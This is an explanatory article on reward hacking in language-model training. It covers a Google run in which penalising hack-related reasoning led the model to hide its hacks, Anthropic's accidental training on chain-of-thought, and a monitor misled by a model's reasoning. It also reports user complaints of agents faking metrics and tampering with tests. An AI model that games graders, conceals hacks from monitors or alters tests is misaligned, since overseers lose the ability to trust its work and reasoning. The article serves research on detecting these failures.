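Google found this effect after a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

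If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of the run, 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A developer who only counted suspicious words would think the problem was shrinking, even though the number of hidden hacks had quadrupled.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison makes the result more convincing than most accounts of a single run, although Google measured the effect only at a small scale.

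Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in larger runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Mythos. This figure doesn't measure how much the exposure changed the model's reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer attempts, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic traced the leak to several configuration mistakes and added safeguards when it rebuilt its environments in April.

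A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when it repeats the model's mistaken conclusions. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on its three main security incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm therefore unreal.

Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon, a production model, rarely tried to game its grading during training. Rare attempts can still matter if they succeed, especially on tasks where honest attempts fail, because GRPO gives a large weight to the only accepted attempt at a task.

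### Which rewards spread a habit

When a habit spreads during training, developers need to know what is causing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can be any recognisable feature of a model's behaviour, such as writing notes to a reviewer.

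A small group of attempts shows why the cause can be hard to identify. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task contain a note to the reviewer. Three of these four pass, compared with one of the four without a note. Under GRPO, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The attempts with notes therefore average +0.5 and the others −0.5, so the update will make notes more common.

There are at least two possible explanations. The grader may grade work more leniently when it comes with a note, in which case the developer should fix the grader. Or the model may tend to write notes when it has solved the task, in which case the notes would spread even with a perfect grader. The developer could tell these apart by deleting the notes and grading the same attempts again. In a production run, many graders and environments affect a trait at once, so finding the main cause requires measuring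 each one's contribution.

The conditional advantage in the experiments with planted triggers also measured how a trait relates to success, but it relied on an oracle and on triggers the researchers had chosen. Apollo Research and its co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report that they verified their framework across different training pipelines and models. They present it as a way to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate discussion of why traits spread. Anthropic's explanation of the notes to "the reviewer" is one such argument. It is plausible, but the company published no measurements showing which environments were responsible.

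### What environments cost

Anthropic's environments outgrew its ability to check them, and suppliers elsewhere describe a similar problem. For Epoch AI, a research organisation, Barber and Denain gathered information in early 2026 from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. They also collected prices from other reports.

| What a developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
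| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive access costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive access. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still small compared with the cost of computing power. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

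The cost of computing also affects how much it makes sense to pay for a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of training on one task with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. A faulty task bought for $200 could therefore waste 12 times its price in computing. Mechanize sells tasks and benefits from the view that cheap ones cost more in the end. Its estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions, since the computing would cost $240 at half the price per token and with a single use. But the general argument holds whenever training on a task costs much more than checking it.

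The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important sign of quality. A model might, for example, search the web for a solution or look through a repository's later history for the change that fixed the bug. One founder said that protecting a task against hacking takes "many many iterations". Others complained about buggy copies of websites and about contractors who might be using language models to do the work. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

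Developers also test whether a task is usefully difficult. Several people wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the true pass rate is 2%, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including a success. However, this test can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one with a faulty checker, because a few attempts pass in both cases. Every pass on the impossible task is a false positive, which training would reinforce. A better test is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the solution. One founder suggested this for tasks that no model attempt passes.

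When a reliable grader is hard to build, developers can instead fine-tune the model on a good attempt that they choose. This needs only one successful attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs attempts with different scores. Someone still has to judge that the chosen attempt is good, but judging one attempt is easier than writing a program that judges every future attempt correctly.

These interviews are a rare source on a private market, but the sample is small and many of the interviewees sell environments. Readers can't tell from the prices how often a purchased task turns out to be faulty.

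### How much of the work still needs people

Besides training on their own attempts, models might improve AI through the code they write, which developers use to build newer models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has taken over some of the work. That conclusion covers research and development as a whole, so it provides little evidence about how reliable rewards need to be when agents learn from their own attempts.

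### Reports from users

Some cheating shows up only after release. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents from websites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Of the 3,607 reports in its published set, 217 (6.0%) are labeled "reward hacking", 87 concern faked metrics and 45 concern tampering with tests. One report can have several labels, so these three categories cover between 217 and 349 reports. Overeagerness is far more common, with 1,566 reports. About 79% of all incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused severe harm.

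The project describes the entries as "Reports, not verified events". A language model assigned the categories, and it may have misread a complaint or repeated a user's mistaken explanation. The counts can't give a rate of cheating, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. An increase could simply mean that more people were using agents. Reward hacking may be especially underreported, since a user will notice a deleted file sooner than a program that passes its tests for the wrong reason.

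There are signs that cheating is becoming less common. Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, though preventing it remained a top priority. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such comparisons depend on the tasks and on what cheating the detector can catch. Thaman found that models took more shortcuts when honest solutions became harder, and in Google's small run, the model mentioned hacking less while its solutions showed more signs of it.
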